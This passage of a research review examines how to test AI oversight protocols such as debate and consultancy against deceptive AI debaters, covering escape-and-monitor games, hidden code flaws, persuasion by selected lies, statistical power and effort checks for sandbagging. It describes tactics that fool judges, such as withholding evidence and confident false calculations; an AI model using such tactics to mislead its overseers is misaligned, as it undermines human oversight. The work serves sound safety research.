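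In the debate game, the Guard is the judge and the Houdini supplies both debaters. The Houdini line stayed flat on a set of questions about common misconceptions. The paper treats this as promising because it suggests that a good judge could remain effective against extremely persuasive debaters. But a more capable Houdini makes both the honest debater and the liar more persuasive, and the two improvements could cancel out. The paper also describes the flat line as an expected result of pitting debaters against each other, so it is not evidence that models stop getting better at deception.

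Three other games have no honest advocate that improves with the deceiver, so they come closer to a one-sided ladder.

- **Mafia.** One player secretly eliminates the others, who try to identify the culprit by discussion and voting. Both roles improved with general ability, detection faster than deception.
- **Backdoor Code.** The Houdini hides a flaw in a working program and the Guard inspects it. Houdinis improved much faster than Guards.
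- **Wargames.** The Houdini plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company, and the Guard plays its monitor. Guards improved, while Houdinis stayed mostly flat.

A deceiver's rating can rise without any improvement in deception, as it did in the code game. To win, a Houdini had to write a program that passed its ordinary tests, produced a wrong output on a chosen input and escaped the Guard's notice. More capable Houdinis won more often because more of their flawed programs worked, but their working flaws were no more likely to escape notice. A debate ladder can have the same fault if its stronger debaters differ from the weaker ones mainly in conceding less often.

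The paper also estimates how well oversight would work when the Houdini is 400 points above the starting Guard in general ability, a gap at which voters would prefer the Houdini's answers about 91% of the time. Oversight can proceed in steps, with a trusted model overseeing a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so the chances of success multiply. With the best number of steps, the estimated overall success rate is 51.7% in debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. These rates fall further as the Houdini becomes stronger.

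Debate's lead is less impressive than it looks, because a judge who guesses between two answers is right half the time. The low figures for the other games come from simple prompted games rather than real attempts at sabotage, and they depend on straight lines fitted to ratings. They are best used to compare the games. The effect of a given gap in ability varies greatly with the task, so each task needs its own ladder.

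### Strengthening one role at a time

In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026), a team at the research group Arcadia Alignment studied debates in which a proposer writes a solution to a problem, a critic attacks it, and a judge estimates the probability that the solution is correct. In some versions the proposer can reply. The team varied the proposer and the critic separately. The main experiments used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 for both roles and a much weaker open model, Qwen3.6-35B, as judge. The 28 problems involved programming, visual puzzles or formal proofs.

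For each problem, the team generated 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, and the judge scored every combination. From this one pool they could calculate what would happen if the proposer picked the best of *n* solutions and the critic the best of *m* critiques. With a pool of 50, the chance that best-of-*n* selects the solution ranked *r*th from the bottom is

(*r*/50)<sup>*n*</sup> − ((*r* − 1)/50)<sup>*n*</sup>.

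For *n* = 10, this gives the top solution an 18% chance. Raising *n* and *m* independently of each other produces a grid like the one above and requires no new debates.

The proposer was not told to lie, but selecting its solutions for the judge's approval favours convincing wrong solutions as well as right ones, so it has some of the effect of strengthening a deceiver. Without a critic, more selection on the programming and proof problems made the judge approve more solutions while fewer of them were correct. Adding a critic largely removed this effect, even though the critic used no selection of its own.

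The fixed critic's score for each solution was an average over many critiques, an advantage the critic wouldn't have in an ordinary debate. According to a follow-up analysis posted under the report, most of the benefit of extra critiques came from this averaging.

Selecting the harshest critiques as well made no significant difference. Arcadia Alignment suggests that the problems may have been too easy, or the pressure on the proposer too weak for a better critic to matter. The team also forbade the critic to concede, so the critic tells the truth when the solution is wrong and argues for a falsehood when it is right. A stronger critic therefore strengthens the honest side on some problems and the dishonest side on others. These effects could cancel out, and reporting results separately for right and wrong solutions would show whether they did.

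One of the report's examples shows how a critic can win with a false calculation. The program was supposed to calculate how long a random walk takes, on average, to visit every point of a branching network. The critic tested it on a centre with two endpoints, said the correct answer was 4 steps, and pointed out that the program gave 6. The judge's estimated probability that the program was correct fell to zero. The program was wrong, but the correct answer is 5. The walk takes one step to reach the first endpoint. Each attempt to reach the other then takes two steps and succeeds half the time, which adds four steps on average. The judge accepted the critic's false calculation because it was specific, and a critic could use an equally specific false calculation against a correct program.

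### Beyond the top rung

Developers want to know about models more capable than any on the ladder, so they have to extrapolate. Even if accuracy is the same at every rung, they can extrapolate only so far. Suppose the measured change in accuracy over 200 rating points is zero, with a margin of error of 4 percentage points either way. For a deceiver 800 points above the bottom rung, the margin grows to 16 percentage points, even if the trend is a straight line.

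*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* gives a reason to expect bends. It models skill in a role as a line with a flat stretch at each end. If *g* is general ability, skill stays at a floor *E*<sub>0</sub> until *g* reaches a threshold *g*<sub>1</sub>. Between *g*<sub>1</sub> and a second threshold *g*<sub>2</sub>, skill is

*E*<sub>0</sub> + *α*(*g* − *g*<sub>1</sub>),

where *α* is the gain in skill per point of general ability. Above *g*<sub>2</sub> it stops rising.

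The researchers checked this by having language models write programs to play a counting game, in which players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a total and whoever reaches 21 wins. The programs were uniformly poor below a certain level of model ability, then improved as ability increased, and levelled off once models found the winning strategy of always leaving the total at 1, 6, 11 or 16.

Accuracy may stay flat across a skill ladder because the liars have already found the best available strategy, so more ability won't help them. It may also stay flat because none of them can yet carry out a strategy that would work, though the next model might. Accuracy alone doesn't distinguish these cases. In the counting game, researchers can recognise when liars have reached the best strategy because they know what it is. Nobody knows the best way to lie about a short story, and the obfuscated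 arguments that the OpenAI team discovered in its physics debates suggest that some effective strategies demand more skill than most debaters have.

Accuracy that is still rising can also fall later. In Arcadia Alignment's results, some of the accuracy curves for debates with a critic had begun to bend downward at the highest levels of selection. The team interprets this as a possible early sign that the proposer was learning to exploit the judge. Selecting among 20 candidates is weak optimization compared with reinforcement learning, so training could push a model well beyond the range they measured.

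The gap between debater and judge matters as much as the debater's own ability. In Khan and colleagues' main ladder, the top debater and the judge were the same model, and the judge was at a disadvantage only because it couldn't read the story. When they had earlier tried a real gap in ability, with GPT-4 debating and Claude 2 judging, debate did not improve on the judge's own answers. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) identifies this gap as the central difficulty in designing such studies. Researchers can hide information from the judge or use a weaker model as judge, but people and far more capable systems will probably differ in other ways too. A judge that is too weak may also be unable to follow the arguments at all.

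The existing ladders also stop below the strongest current models. The top models were GPT-4-Turbo in Khan and colleagues' study and Gemini 1.5 Pro in Kenton and colleagues', both long out of date. Even Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5, the debaters in the 2026 experiments, are weaker than the leading models of December 2026. A developer who wants to rely on a ladder for a particular model should therefore use that model as the liar on the top rung and test it against both equally strong and weaker honest debaters.

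## Positive controls and sample size

Judges' accuracy can stay flat as the liars become more skilled because even the best liar tested was too weak to deceive anyone. Researchers can test for this with a positive control, in which the same dishonest side faces a judge known to have weak protection. If it misleads that judge but not a protected one, the protection probably made the difference. If it misleads neither, the experiment lacked assay sensitivity, and its null result is no evidence that the protocol works. The study also needs enough sessions, because a small sample may not reveal even a strong liar's effect.

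### Consultancy as a control

Consultancy is the obvious control for debate because it removes the opponent. In the story experiments of Michael and colleagues, the human liars passed this control, misleading the judge in 40% of the consultancies in which they lied. GPT-4 misled the judge in 13% of its own, which failed the control. These figures are rough. If half of the human consultants lied, the 40% comes from about 48 sessions, with a 95% confidence interval of 26% to 54%.

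Passing this control shows that lone liars left plenty of errors for an opponent to correct, but not that they drew judges to answers the judges would otherwise have rejected. The judges knew almost nothing about the story, so one who ignored the consultant and guessed at random would have been wrong 50% of the time. Judges who faced a human liar were wrong no more often than that, perhaps because even a liar has to quote real passages. To measure whether liars mislead judges, researchers need a comparison group that hears from nobody. Khan and colleagues included one in their later experiments on the same kind of story, and people who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time.

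Ideally, the control differs from the test only in the safeguard. Both teams gave a consultant twice as much space per turn as a debater, so that judges would read similar amounts under either protocol. A dishonest consultant therefore had twice as much space per turn as a dishonest debater, which may explain some of its success. A third condition, with a consultant held to a debater's limit, would separate the effect of the extra space from the effect of having no opponent.

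In other respects, the later experiment was better controlled. Each of its 21 human judges handled about equal numbers of debates and consultancies over the same four weeks, whereas the 2023 team introduced consultancy months after debate. When GPT-4-Turbo argued, judges chose the wrong answer in 22% of consultancies and 12% of debates.

### Better consultants and worse verdicts

The consultancy results of Khan and colleagues with model judges are the best-known example of a control that gets stronger with the liar's skill. A little algebra helps in reading them. Let *h* be the share of sessions in which the judge believes a consultant who is right, and *d* the share in which the judge believes one who is wrong. The consultant is right half the time, so

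judge accuracy = (1 + *h* − *d*) / 2.

The judge agrees with the consultant in (*h* + *d*) / 2 of all sessions. Making consultants more persuasive lowers accuracy only if *d* rises by more than *h*.

As Khan and colleagues chose each argument from more candidates, consultants became more persuasive when arguing for wrong answers, relative to right ones, and accuracy fell. Similar selection raised accuracy in debate. Khan and colleagues suggest that developers' training had already made the models good at defending right answers, which left them more room to improve at defending wrong ones.

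This contrast shows that best-of-*N* selection can improve lies as well as true arguments, and that the experiment could detect the harm those lies did. The rising accuracy in debate therefore can't be explained by selection improving only true arguments.

But the judge may have been too easy to fool. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reports that the judge agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. Even if it believed every consultant who was right, it must have believed at least 80% of those who were wrong, so its accuracy could not exceed 60%. As agreement approaches 100%, accuracy must approach 50%, whichever consultant is arguing. A judge that agrees with everyone will accept a clumsy lie as readily as a clever one, so deceiving it is weak evidence of a consultant's skill. Khan and colleagues also found that longer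 consultancies made the judge more accurate, and they suspect that asking more questions made it less inclined to agree.

The self-play team therefore trained its judge on human verdicts, partly to make it less agreeable. It then trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, as a consultant to persuade this judge. The judge's agreement rose from 36% to about 50%, while its accuracy showed no trend and averaged 68%. If accuracy was close to that average both before and after training, the formula gives the two rates separately.

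| Consultant | Judge agrees | Judge accuracy | Believed when right | Believed when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training to persuade | 36% | 68% | 54% | 18% |
| After training to persuade | 50% | 68% | 68% | 32% |

On these figures, the consultant's lies succeeded almost twice as often after training. Accuracy alone hides this because true claims gained just as much.

The consultancy baseline of Carro and colleagues has the same limitation when used as a control. Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others, and the human judges' accuracy went from 51.25% before the consultancy to 48.75% after. The consultant may have persuaded hardly any judges, or many in both directions, and we would need separate results for true and false statements to tell which.

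### Whether the skill carries over to debate

A liar who succeeds by withholding passages when arguing alone may fail against an opponent who can quote them. Withholding was the main tactic in Khan and colleagues' experiment. In 74% of the consultancies that human judges got wrong, the judge couldn't get the key evidence from a lying consultant.

Training for debate and training for consultancy also produce different habits. In the self-play experiments, the trained debater quoted 96% more words from the story than it had before training. The trained consultant quoted about 70% fewer, though that change was barely significant, and 98% of the quotations in its second speech repeated those in its first. The team then had the same models judged by GPT-4o, which had played no part in the training. Win rates with GPT-4o and with the original judge had a correlation of 0.98 for debaters but only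 0.51 for consultants. Much of what the consultants learned seems to have been specific to the judge they trained with. If a consultant's skill carries over poorly even to another judge who hears no opponent, a researcher can't assume that it carries over to debate.

A positive control is more relevant to debate if the liar faces an opponent. One option is to weaken a safeguard other than the opponent. When Khan and colleagues removed verified quotations and left only the debaters' own words, accuracy fell in both debate and consultancy because liars could invent more freely. Another option is to weaken the opponent. In the tournament, GPT-4-Turbo won at least 64% of its debates when it lied against an honest GPT-3.5-Turbo, but about 24% against an honest copy of itself, on different questions. The stronger model could therefore win debates with lies, and an equal opponent usually stopped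 it. This is better evidence about debate than successful consultancies are, although it doesn't show that anyone had found the best lie.

Researchers could also collect false arguments that misled a judge in consultancy, give each one to a debater as an opening speech, and let an honest opponent answer. If the arguments now failed, the opponent's reply would be the obvious explanation. Another group of judges should read the same openings with no reply, because some of the original successes will have been luck.

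### Screening manipulations on other judges

Liu and colleagues used a different kind of control when they screened their manipulated debates on six language models. Psychologists call this a manipulation check, which tests whether a treatment did anything before researchers interpret its effect on the outcome. To check quality, Liu and colleagues also had a model grade each side's arguments and required both sides to score at least 27 out of 30, so the manipulated side could not win simply because its opponent was incompetent.

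The final set had 64 manipulated debates and 4 unmanipulated ones, based on four detective stories. Each of the four devices appeared on each side of each story in two versions. Moving the manipulation from the second speaker to the first raised the first speaker's share of verdicts from 49.7% to 66.9%, a difference of 17.2 points. The paper reports half of that difference, 8.6 points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2), as the shift.

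The unmanipulated debates complicate this result, because manipulation detectably helped only the second speaker. That speaker's share of verdicts rose from 29.2% without manipulation to 50.3% with it, a rise with a 95% interval of about 8 to 34 points. The first speaker won 70.8% without manipulation and slightly less when using it, a change indistinguishable from zero. The paper's statistical model hides this difference because it assumes that manipulation helps both speakers equally on the log-odds scale. Only 72 people read the unmanipulated debates, so the difference between speakers may be partly chance.

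Across the 64 debates, 97 of the six models' 384 published verdicts changed from the verdict on the unmanipulated version, all toward the manipulated side. This 25-point shift is about three times the shift among people. Some of the gap comes from selection, because the team used these same verdicts to choose the debates. The rest may reflect real differences between models and people.

The screen was also fairly lenient. In 38 of the 64 debates, only one model changed its verdict. Suppose a rewrite has no real effect, three models start on each side, and each model flips at random 10% of the time. The rewrite passes if at least one of three models flips toward the manipulated side and none of the other three flips away, which has probability

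(1 − 0.9<sup>3</sup>) × 0.9<sup>3</sup> ≈ 0.20.

A team that regenerates every failure until it passes would approve a useless rewrite after about five attempts on average. Researchers who screen this way should report how many versions they discarded and retest the survivors with judges that took no part in the selection, such as other models.

Selecting manipulations that had already moved a model doesn't invalidate the 8.6-point shift, because people judged the debates only after the screening. But the shift measures the effect of those manipulations, not of manipulation in general. Screening this way is reasonable for a test of oversight, since a real deceiver would also discard lies that didn't work. If people had shown no shift, the screening would have ruled out completely inert manipulations as the reason, but the manipulations might still have worked only on models.

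Asking people whether they had noticed anything would have been a poor substitute, since a deception can work without anyone noticing it. Of those who read a manipulated debate, 55% reported biased arguing, but so did 49% of those who read an unmanipulated one.

Although 369 people took part, only 72 to 76 saw each device. The study would have needed roughly 340 people for jargon alone to have an 80% chance of detecting its estimated effect of 7.2 points. The interval around the overall shift reflects variation between people, not between stories. Accuracy ranged from 29% on one story to 72% on another, so four more stories could have given a noticeably different result. Each story also had a fixed speaking order, so the finding that judges were more accurate when the truthful side spoke first (63% against 41%) compares two stories with two others.

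### Checking the honest side

Elasky and colleagues propose a check, before the main experiment, for whether a weak honest side could produce a null result. They ask the critic whether each proposed solution is correct, and ask the judge the same question without the critic's help. The score weighs right and wrong solutions equally, so approving everything scores poorly. If the critic doesn't outscore the judge, it has no better judgment to offer.

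Debate helped in the three pairings where the critic was clearly ahead of the judge. It had no measurable effect in the other two, where the critic led by 0.7 points in one and trailed slightly in the other. A more familiar measure, how much better a model is at checking solutions than at producing them, did not distinguish the two groups. All five debater models were better at checking.

The judge must also use the critic. Elasky and colleagues reviewed transcripts to see how often judges who reached a correct verdict had worked through the solution themselves. In the pairings where debate helped, they had done so at least 78% of the time. In one pairing where it didn't help, the rate was 67% to 82% without a critic and 16% to 31% with one. Both problems occurred in the same two pairings, so we can't tell from this experiment which mattered more.

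Another test supports the explanation based on the critic's lead. The team took the debates from a pairing in which debate had helped and replaced the judge with a stronger one, as capable as the debaters. Debate's advantage over consultancy fell from 14.0 points to 3.3 because the consultancy score rose from 69.2 to 80.5, while the debate score barely changed (83.3 to 83.7). A small difference between protocols can therefore mean that the judge needed little help.

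This may explain other weak results. Kenton and colleagues found small gains or none when the judge could see everything the debaters saw, which is also when a debater has the least to add. In the 2023 GPT-4 debates, 35% of the quoted material had already appeared in the same debate, compared with 3% in debates between people, so the honest side was adding little new evidence. Elasky and colleagues caution that their check does not apply directly to debates with assigned answers, because a debater's stance there is not evidence of its judgment. A rough substitute is how often judges believe an honest consultant, and by that measure GPT-4 was weaker than the human consultants.

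### What the GPT-4 null can exclude

Even if GPT-4 had been a strong liar and a strong opponent, the 2023 experiment would have been too small to show that debate made no difference. Michael and colleagues found judges right in 78% of 87 GPT-4 debates and 80% of 76 GPT-4 consultancies. The difference is −2 percentage points. Its standard error, which measures how much such a difference varies by chance, is

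√(0.78 × 0.22 / 87 + 0.80 × 0.20 / 76) ≈ 0.064,

or 6.4 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about −14.5 to +10.5 points. Debate could have made judges much worse, or it could have helped them by the 10 points seen when people argued.

A study of this size would detect a true 10-point gain only about 35% of the time. To detect it 80% of the time, the team would have needed about 260 sessions of each kind, but it collected only 413 across all four conditions.

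The 10-point gain is uncertain, with an interval of about 0 to 21 points by the same method. Debate's advantage was 12 points larger with human debaters than with GPT-4, but that difference has an interval of roughly −4 to 28. The data therefore don't establish that debate helped more with human debaters, even though one comparison was significant and the other was not.

The same caution applies to Carro and colleagues, who report that judges' accuracy rose significantly after debate (from 41.3% to 57.6%) but not after consultancy. The percentages are consistent with 92 judges in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group. If those were the group sizes, final accuracy was 9 points higher after debate, with an interval of about −6 to 24 points. The debate group had also started 10 points lower, so it had more mistakes to correct. Testing directly whether the two groups changed by different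 amounts would be more informative than testing each group separately.

All these intervals are calculated as if sessions were independent. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that theirs were not strictly independent, because the same participants returned many times and some sessions shared a story or a question. The true uncertainty is probably larger than the intervals show.

### Equivalence tests

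An ordinary significance test assumes no difference between two protocols, so failing to reject that assumption doesn't show that they are equally good. An equivalence test instead assumes that they differ by at least some margin, which researchers first set to the smallest difference that would matter in practice. They then test two claims, that the true difference is at or above the margin and that it is at or below minus the margin. If they can reject both at the 5% level, they conclude that the difference is smaller than the margin in either direction. This is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between minus the margin and the margin.

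For the GPT-4 sessions, the 90% interval is about −12.5 to +8.5 points, so they fail the test even with a generous margin of 10 points. Elasky and colleagues' two null results are much more precise because each comes from using both protocols to judge the same solutions to more than 900 programming problems.

| Judge's score in debate minus consultancy | Estimate | 95% interval | Equivalent within 10 points? | Equivalent within 5 points? |
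|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, stories (accuracy) | −2 | −14.5 to 10.5 | No | No |
| gpt-oss-120B with gpt-oss-20B as judge, programming (balanced score) | 1.4 | −0.9 to 3.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Qwen3.5-35B with Qwen3-4B as judge, programming (balanced score) | −0.2 | −3.4 to 3.1 | Yes | Yes |

Elasky and colleagues are careful to say that their null results show no gain larger than about 3 to 5 points, rather than no gain at all. Neither result would pass if the margin were 2 points.

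Researchers have to fix the equivalence margin before they see the results, since almost any null result looks like equivalence if the margin is wide enough. Narrower margins require more sessions. If two protocols are both 80% accurate, a study needs about 270 sessions of each to have an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 10 percentage points, and about 1,100 of each for 5 points.

An equivalence test also can't replace a positive control. A weak liar shrinks the difference between the two protocols' results, which makes equivalence easier to show. GPT-4's lies succeeded so rarely that a very large experiment with the same liar could have found debate and consultancy equivalent within 10 points, even if debate exposes every lie.

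### The rule of three

A no-harm null can be more extreme, with no successful deception at all. The rule of three gives the highest success rate that remains plausible. If a dishonest side succeeds with probability *p* on each of *n* independent attempts, the chance that every attempt fails is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> ≈ 3/*n*.

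With no successes in 60 attempts, the upper 95% confidence bound on the success rate is about 5%. Lowering the bound to 1% takes about 300 attempts without a success, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000.

The attempts have to be independent. Suppose six debaters make ten attempts each and all 60 fail. If debaters who know a certain trick always succeed and the rest always fail, the 60 failures amount to only six observations, and up to 39% of such debaters could know the trick, at 95% confidence. Recruiting more debaters would lower that limit, but running more sessions with the same six would not.

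Researchers also can't apply the rule to a perfect record they picked out afterwards. The two best judges in Michael and colleagues' study made no mistakes in 36 human debates, which would seem to limit their error rate to about 8%. But they were singled out because they made no mistakes, and among enough judges of ordinary ability, a few will have a perfect record by luck. To use the bound, the team would have had to choose those two judges before counting their errors in new debates.

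Even a valid bound applies only to the adversary in the experiment. If student debaters fail sixty times, that doesn't limit how often a model that argues better would succeed, or how often the same students would succeed after one of them discovers a lie that works.

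## Effort checks: from psychology to language models

Sixty failed deceptions are poor evidence that an oversight protocol works if the dishonest side was barely trying. Neuropsychologists have a similar problem. A patient who does badly on memory tests after a car accident may have a damaged memory, or may be answering wrongly on purpose because a compensation claim depends on the result. The scores alone often can't show which. Neuropsychologists therefore add performance validity tests, which check whether the other scores are believable rather than measure the patient's ability.

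### Tests that look harder than they are

*Testing Claims of Crime-Related Amnesia* describes a well-known example, the Test of Memory Malingering. The examinee looks at 50 line drawings of common objects. The examiner then shows each drawing beside a new one and asks which of the two was in the set. They go through both steps twice, and the examiner sometimes repeats the questions 15 minutes later. Recognising a picture is so easy that people with genuine brain disorders do well on the test. But the task looks demanding, and people who are faking tend not to know how easy it is, so they get too many wrong. A score below 45 on the second or the delayed round is a sign of feigning. *A Review of Approaches to Detecting Malingering in Forensic Contexts* calls this a floor-effect strategy, because it relies on fakers' mistaken ideas about what an impaired person cannot do.

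Very low scores show something more. Someone with no memory of the drawings would have to guess, and would get about 25 of the 50 right. The probability of getting 18 or fewer right by guessing is

P(*X* ≤ 18) = Σ<sub>*k*=0</sub><sup>18</sup> C(50, *k*) / 2<sup>50</sup> ≈ 0.03,

where C(50, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items out of 50. A score of 18 therefore suggests that the examinee recognised many of the right drawings and deliberately picked the others. A score of 10 leaves almost no doubt, since guessing produces one that low about once in 84,000 attempts. To avoid the right answers so consistently, the examinee has to know them, so a below-chance score is evidence of ability as well as intent.

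Sherman, Slick and Iverson (2020) write in *Multidimensional Malingering Criteria for Neuropsychological Assessment* that they had once expected many malingerers to score below chance, but that later research showed many, perhaps most, do not. A faker who gets 35 right does worse than most real patients, but that score doesn't prove intent.

Psychologists used to call these "effort tests". Sweet, Heilbronner and colleagues (2021) argue in *American Academy of Clinical Neuropsychology (AACN) 2021 consensus statement on validity assessment* that the name is misleading, because someone who scores below chance may be working hard to fail. The tests also classify a performance only as credible or not credible, so they don't distinguish a half-hearted examinee from one who tried a little harder.

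### How often the checks are wrong

Besides stand-alone tests, neuropsychologists use embedded indicators, which are implausible scores or patterns within ordinary ability tests, such as a test of repeating strings of digits. These indicators take no extra time but detect fewer invalid performances than stand-alone tests.

A stricter cut-off catches more invalid performances but also fails more genuinely impaired people. Specificity is the share of genuinely impaired people who pass, and sensitivity is the share of invalid performances that the test catches. Psychologists usually set the cut-off so that specificity is at least 90%. *Performance validity in outpatients with multiple sclerosis and cognitive complaints* gives both figures for a word-recognition test scored out of 90. With a cut-off of 84, specificity is 90% and sensitivity is 84%. Lowering the cut-off to 82 raises specificity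 to 95% but reduces sensitivity to 67%.

The chance that someone who fails the test is faking also depends on how common faking is. Sherman and colleagues cite estimates of up to 40% in injury and disability claims and under 10% among medical patients with nothing to gain. With the cut-off of 84, about 85% of the people who fail would be faking if the rate were 40%, but 48% if it were 10%.

Giving more tests produces more false alarms. If nine tests each wrongly fail 10% of honest patients, and their errors are independent, 61% of honest patients will fail at least one. Diagnostic rules therefore ask for more than a single failure. The most widely used rules come from a 1999 paper by Slick, Sherman and Iverson, which sorted malingering into definite, probable and possible cases and reserved "definite" for below-chance scores. Their 2020 revision has a single category with four requirements:

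- The examinee has a substantial external incentive.
- The examination shows signs of feigning, such as one below-chance score or at least two failed validity tests.
- The results clash with medical records, other people's accounts or the known course of the condition.
- No other condition fully explains the behaviour.

Sweet and colleagues accept most of this but doubt the third requirement, because some examinees have few records to compare.

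Passing an effort check is weaker evidence than failing one. *Joint Factor Performance Validity* reports that a shortened version of the Word Memory Test, a popular check, flags only 50% to 62% of the people who fail the full version.

These checks matter because poor effort can lower test scores more than brain injury does. Green, Rohling and colleagues (2001) averaged 43 test scores for each of 904 patients, more than half of whom had head injuries. Patients who failed the Word Memory Test averaged 1.20 standard deviations below those who passed. Poor effort lowered scores 4.5 times as much as moderate to severe brain injury did. Critics reply that part of the Word Memory Test measures memory, so a bad memory could lower scores on both it and the other tests. If effort matters even half as much in debate, a ranking of liars by their success could largely reflect how hard each one tried.

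### People whom researchers ask to fake

To find out whether a validity test works, researchers need people they know are faking. In a simulation study, they ask healthy volunteers to pretend to have memory damage. They often coach the volunteers on how real patients behave, and may offer a bonus for faking without getting caught. Omer and Braw (2021), in *The Multi-Level Pattern Memory Test (MPMT)*, tested a new measure this way and found that it distinguished simulators from honest volunteers, though somewhat less well than the Test of Memory Malingering.

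In *Using the yes/no recognition response pattern to detect memory malingering*, 16 of 20 simulators failed the Test of Memory Malingering, and none of the honest volunteers did. The other four simulators may have faked skilfully, or they may have ignored the instruction to fake and done their best. Researchers can separate these cases with a manipulation check, in which they ask participants afterwards whether and how they followed the instruction.

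This study's questionnaire checked whether participants had realized that the tests were meant to detect faking. Eight of the 20 simulators named the Test of Memory Malingering as a test for faking. None singled out a less familiar recognition test, but it caught only 14 of the 20.

Coaching can help simulators avoid detection. *The effect of coaching on the simulated malingering of memory impairment* compares uncoached and coached simulators on a word-learning test. With a cut-off that cleared 72% of real patients, one score caught 47.5% of the uncoached simulators but only 22.6% of the coached ones.

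Sweet and colleagues regard simulation as an inexpensive way to show that a new test could work. They want researchers to confirm the result on people with real incentives to fake, because volunteers who are only pretending may behave differently.

A debate experiment is a simulation study because the researchers tell some participants to deceive. They can't interpret the results without knowing whether those participants did so. Yet oversight papers rarely report a manipulation check on the dishonest side.

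### Why a debater is not a patient

Validity tests look for abilities that patients hide when they stand to gain by failing. A debater normally gains by winning, so a dishonest debater who underperforms is more likely to be bored, to think the case is hopeless, to dislike lying or, in the case of a language model, to have been trained for honesty. These reasons affect the speeches differently. A bored student debater writes very little, whereas a reluctant one may write a full and careful speech that never quite asserts the falsehood.

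In a consultancy, a below-chance score doesn't show intent to fail either. GPT-4's lies as a consultant worked only 13% of the time, far below the 50% expected from guessing, but the judge could have lowered that score by noticing that the lies were clumsy. On the picture test, only the examinee's own knowledge can push the score so low.

Neuropsychologists also have norms. They have tested many impaired people, so they know that such people can recognise 45 drawings out of 50. Nobody has comparable figures for how often a liar with modest skill should deceive a judge when trying to.

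### Three checks that researchers could try

The checks in this section are proposals modelled on the clinical tests, and none is established practice in oversight research.

Researchers could include some easy lies that any willing deceiver should manage. For example, a consultant with no opponent could try to convince a judge who hasn't read the story that a minor character's coat was grey when it was brown. To set a pass mark, the researchers would first give the same task, with similar judges, to people known to be willing to deceive. If those people succeed 90% of the time, only about 4% of them would succeed with 15 or fewer lies out of 20, so a debater who did that badly was probably not trying to deceive. The easy lies would have to look like the rest of the experiment, or a debater might make an effort only on those. Passing would show that a debater was willing to deceive, but not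 that it worked hard on difficult lies.

The time and evidence a debater used would be the embedded indicators. The software could record how long a debater spent on each speech, how many passages it opened, how much of its quoted material was new, and whether it answered the opponent's last point. For a language model, researchers could also read any hidden reasoning to see whether it was planning how to persuade the judge. Extra time is ambiguous, since a debater may be slow because the task is hard. Spending very little time and quoting nothing would be stronger evidence of low effort.

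Comparing a debater's dishonest speeches with their own honest ones allows for differences in talent and diligence between debaters. Someone who uses three quotations per speech when defending the right answer and none when defending the wrong one knows how to argue, so the gap may reflect a lack of effort. Some gap is natural, however, because a story usually contains less support for a false answer. Questions that have no correct answer can avoid this problem, since neither side starts with better evidence.

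### Arguing against one's own beliefs

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, used questions of that kind, mostly moral dilemmas. They point out that experiments with an answer key treat defending a wrong answer as lying, but a speaker lies only if they believe the claim is false. A debater may defend a wrong answer because it mistakenly believes it, or argue insincerely for a right answer it rejects.

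Training for honesty shouldn't hold back a debater on the dishonest side that believes the wrong answer it is defending, so its success is no evidence that it can or will lie. Researchers could ask each debater for its own answer before assigning sides, then report separately how well it does when defending answers it had rejected.

To measure what four models believed, the team asked each one every question five times and took its most common answer. The team then reworded the questions and dropped any on which a model changed its answer, which left 145 of the 300. The models were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each debated all the others on both sides of every question, with a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as judge.

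All four models had higher Elo ratings when they argued for what they believed. When they argued against their beliefs, the ratings fell most sharply for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the two weaker debaters. Consultants were also more persuasive when they agreed with the answer they were defending.

A different model, GPT-5-chat, then compared pairs of arguments that one debater had written for opposite sides of the same question, without being told which side the debater believed. For all four models, it rated the arguments against the debater's own belief as clearer and more relevant. Those arguments also tended to contain more evidence and to attack the opponent more. A check based on writing quality would therefore have found no lack of effort when the models argued against their beliefs, even though they won less often.

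Carro and colleagues suggest that lying may take more mental work and so produce more elaborate arguments, as it can in people, but they doubt how far the comparison holds. The judge's own opinions offer a simpler explanation. In simultaneous debates, where neither side sees the other's new speech before writing its own, the judge's verdicts on a given question favoured the same side 84.5% of the time, whoever was arguing. The models also shared many beliefs, such as consistently putting obeying the law above keeping a promise.

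An illustration shows how much this could explain. Suppose the judge picks its preferred side in 85% of debates regardless of the arguments, and a debater shares the judge's preference on 80% of questions. The debater will win

0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.71

of its debates when it argues for its beliefs and 29% when it argues against them, even if believing a claim has no effect on how well it argues. Debaters facing an unsympathetic judge may also write fuller arguments because they have more to prove, which would account for the quality ratings.

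Questions on which the models disagree would be a cleaner test. If one model believes that a lie was justified and another does not, both can argue that it was justified, before the same judge and against the same opponent. Any difference in their results, after allowing for general skill, would then reflect belief. The tournament already had every model argue both sides, so its records may contain enough of these disagreements.

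The team also tested willingness directly by letting models choose a side. Models rarely chose against their beliefs unless the team described a judge whose outlook conflicted with those beliefs. Then they often switched to the side the judge would like. So these models would argue against their own views to win, at least on matters of opinion. They may be less willing to state a known falsehood about a text.

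### Debaters that give their side away

The clearest sign of resistance is a self-defeating argument, in which a debater admits or hints that its own answer is wrong. The models in Khan and colleagues' experiments often made such arguments even when told not to.

It can help to ask for the lie in stages. On algebra questions, GPT-4 revealed by default that its answer was wrong. It almost stopped doing so when it was told to identify mistakes that could lead to that answer, pick one, and write the solution as a confident student would. But a model imitating a student's mistake isn't working out what a particular judge will believe, so it may not be a strong liar even if it never reveals that its answer is wrong.

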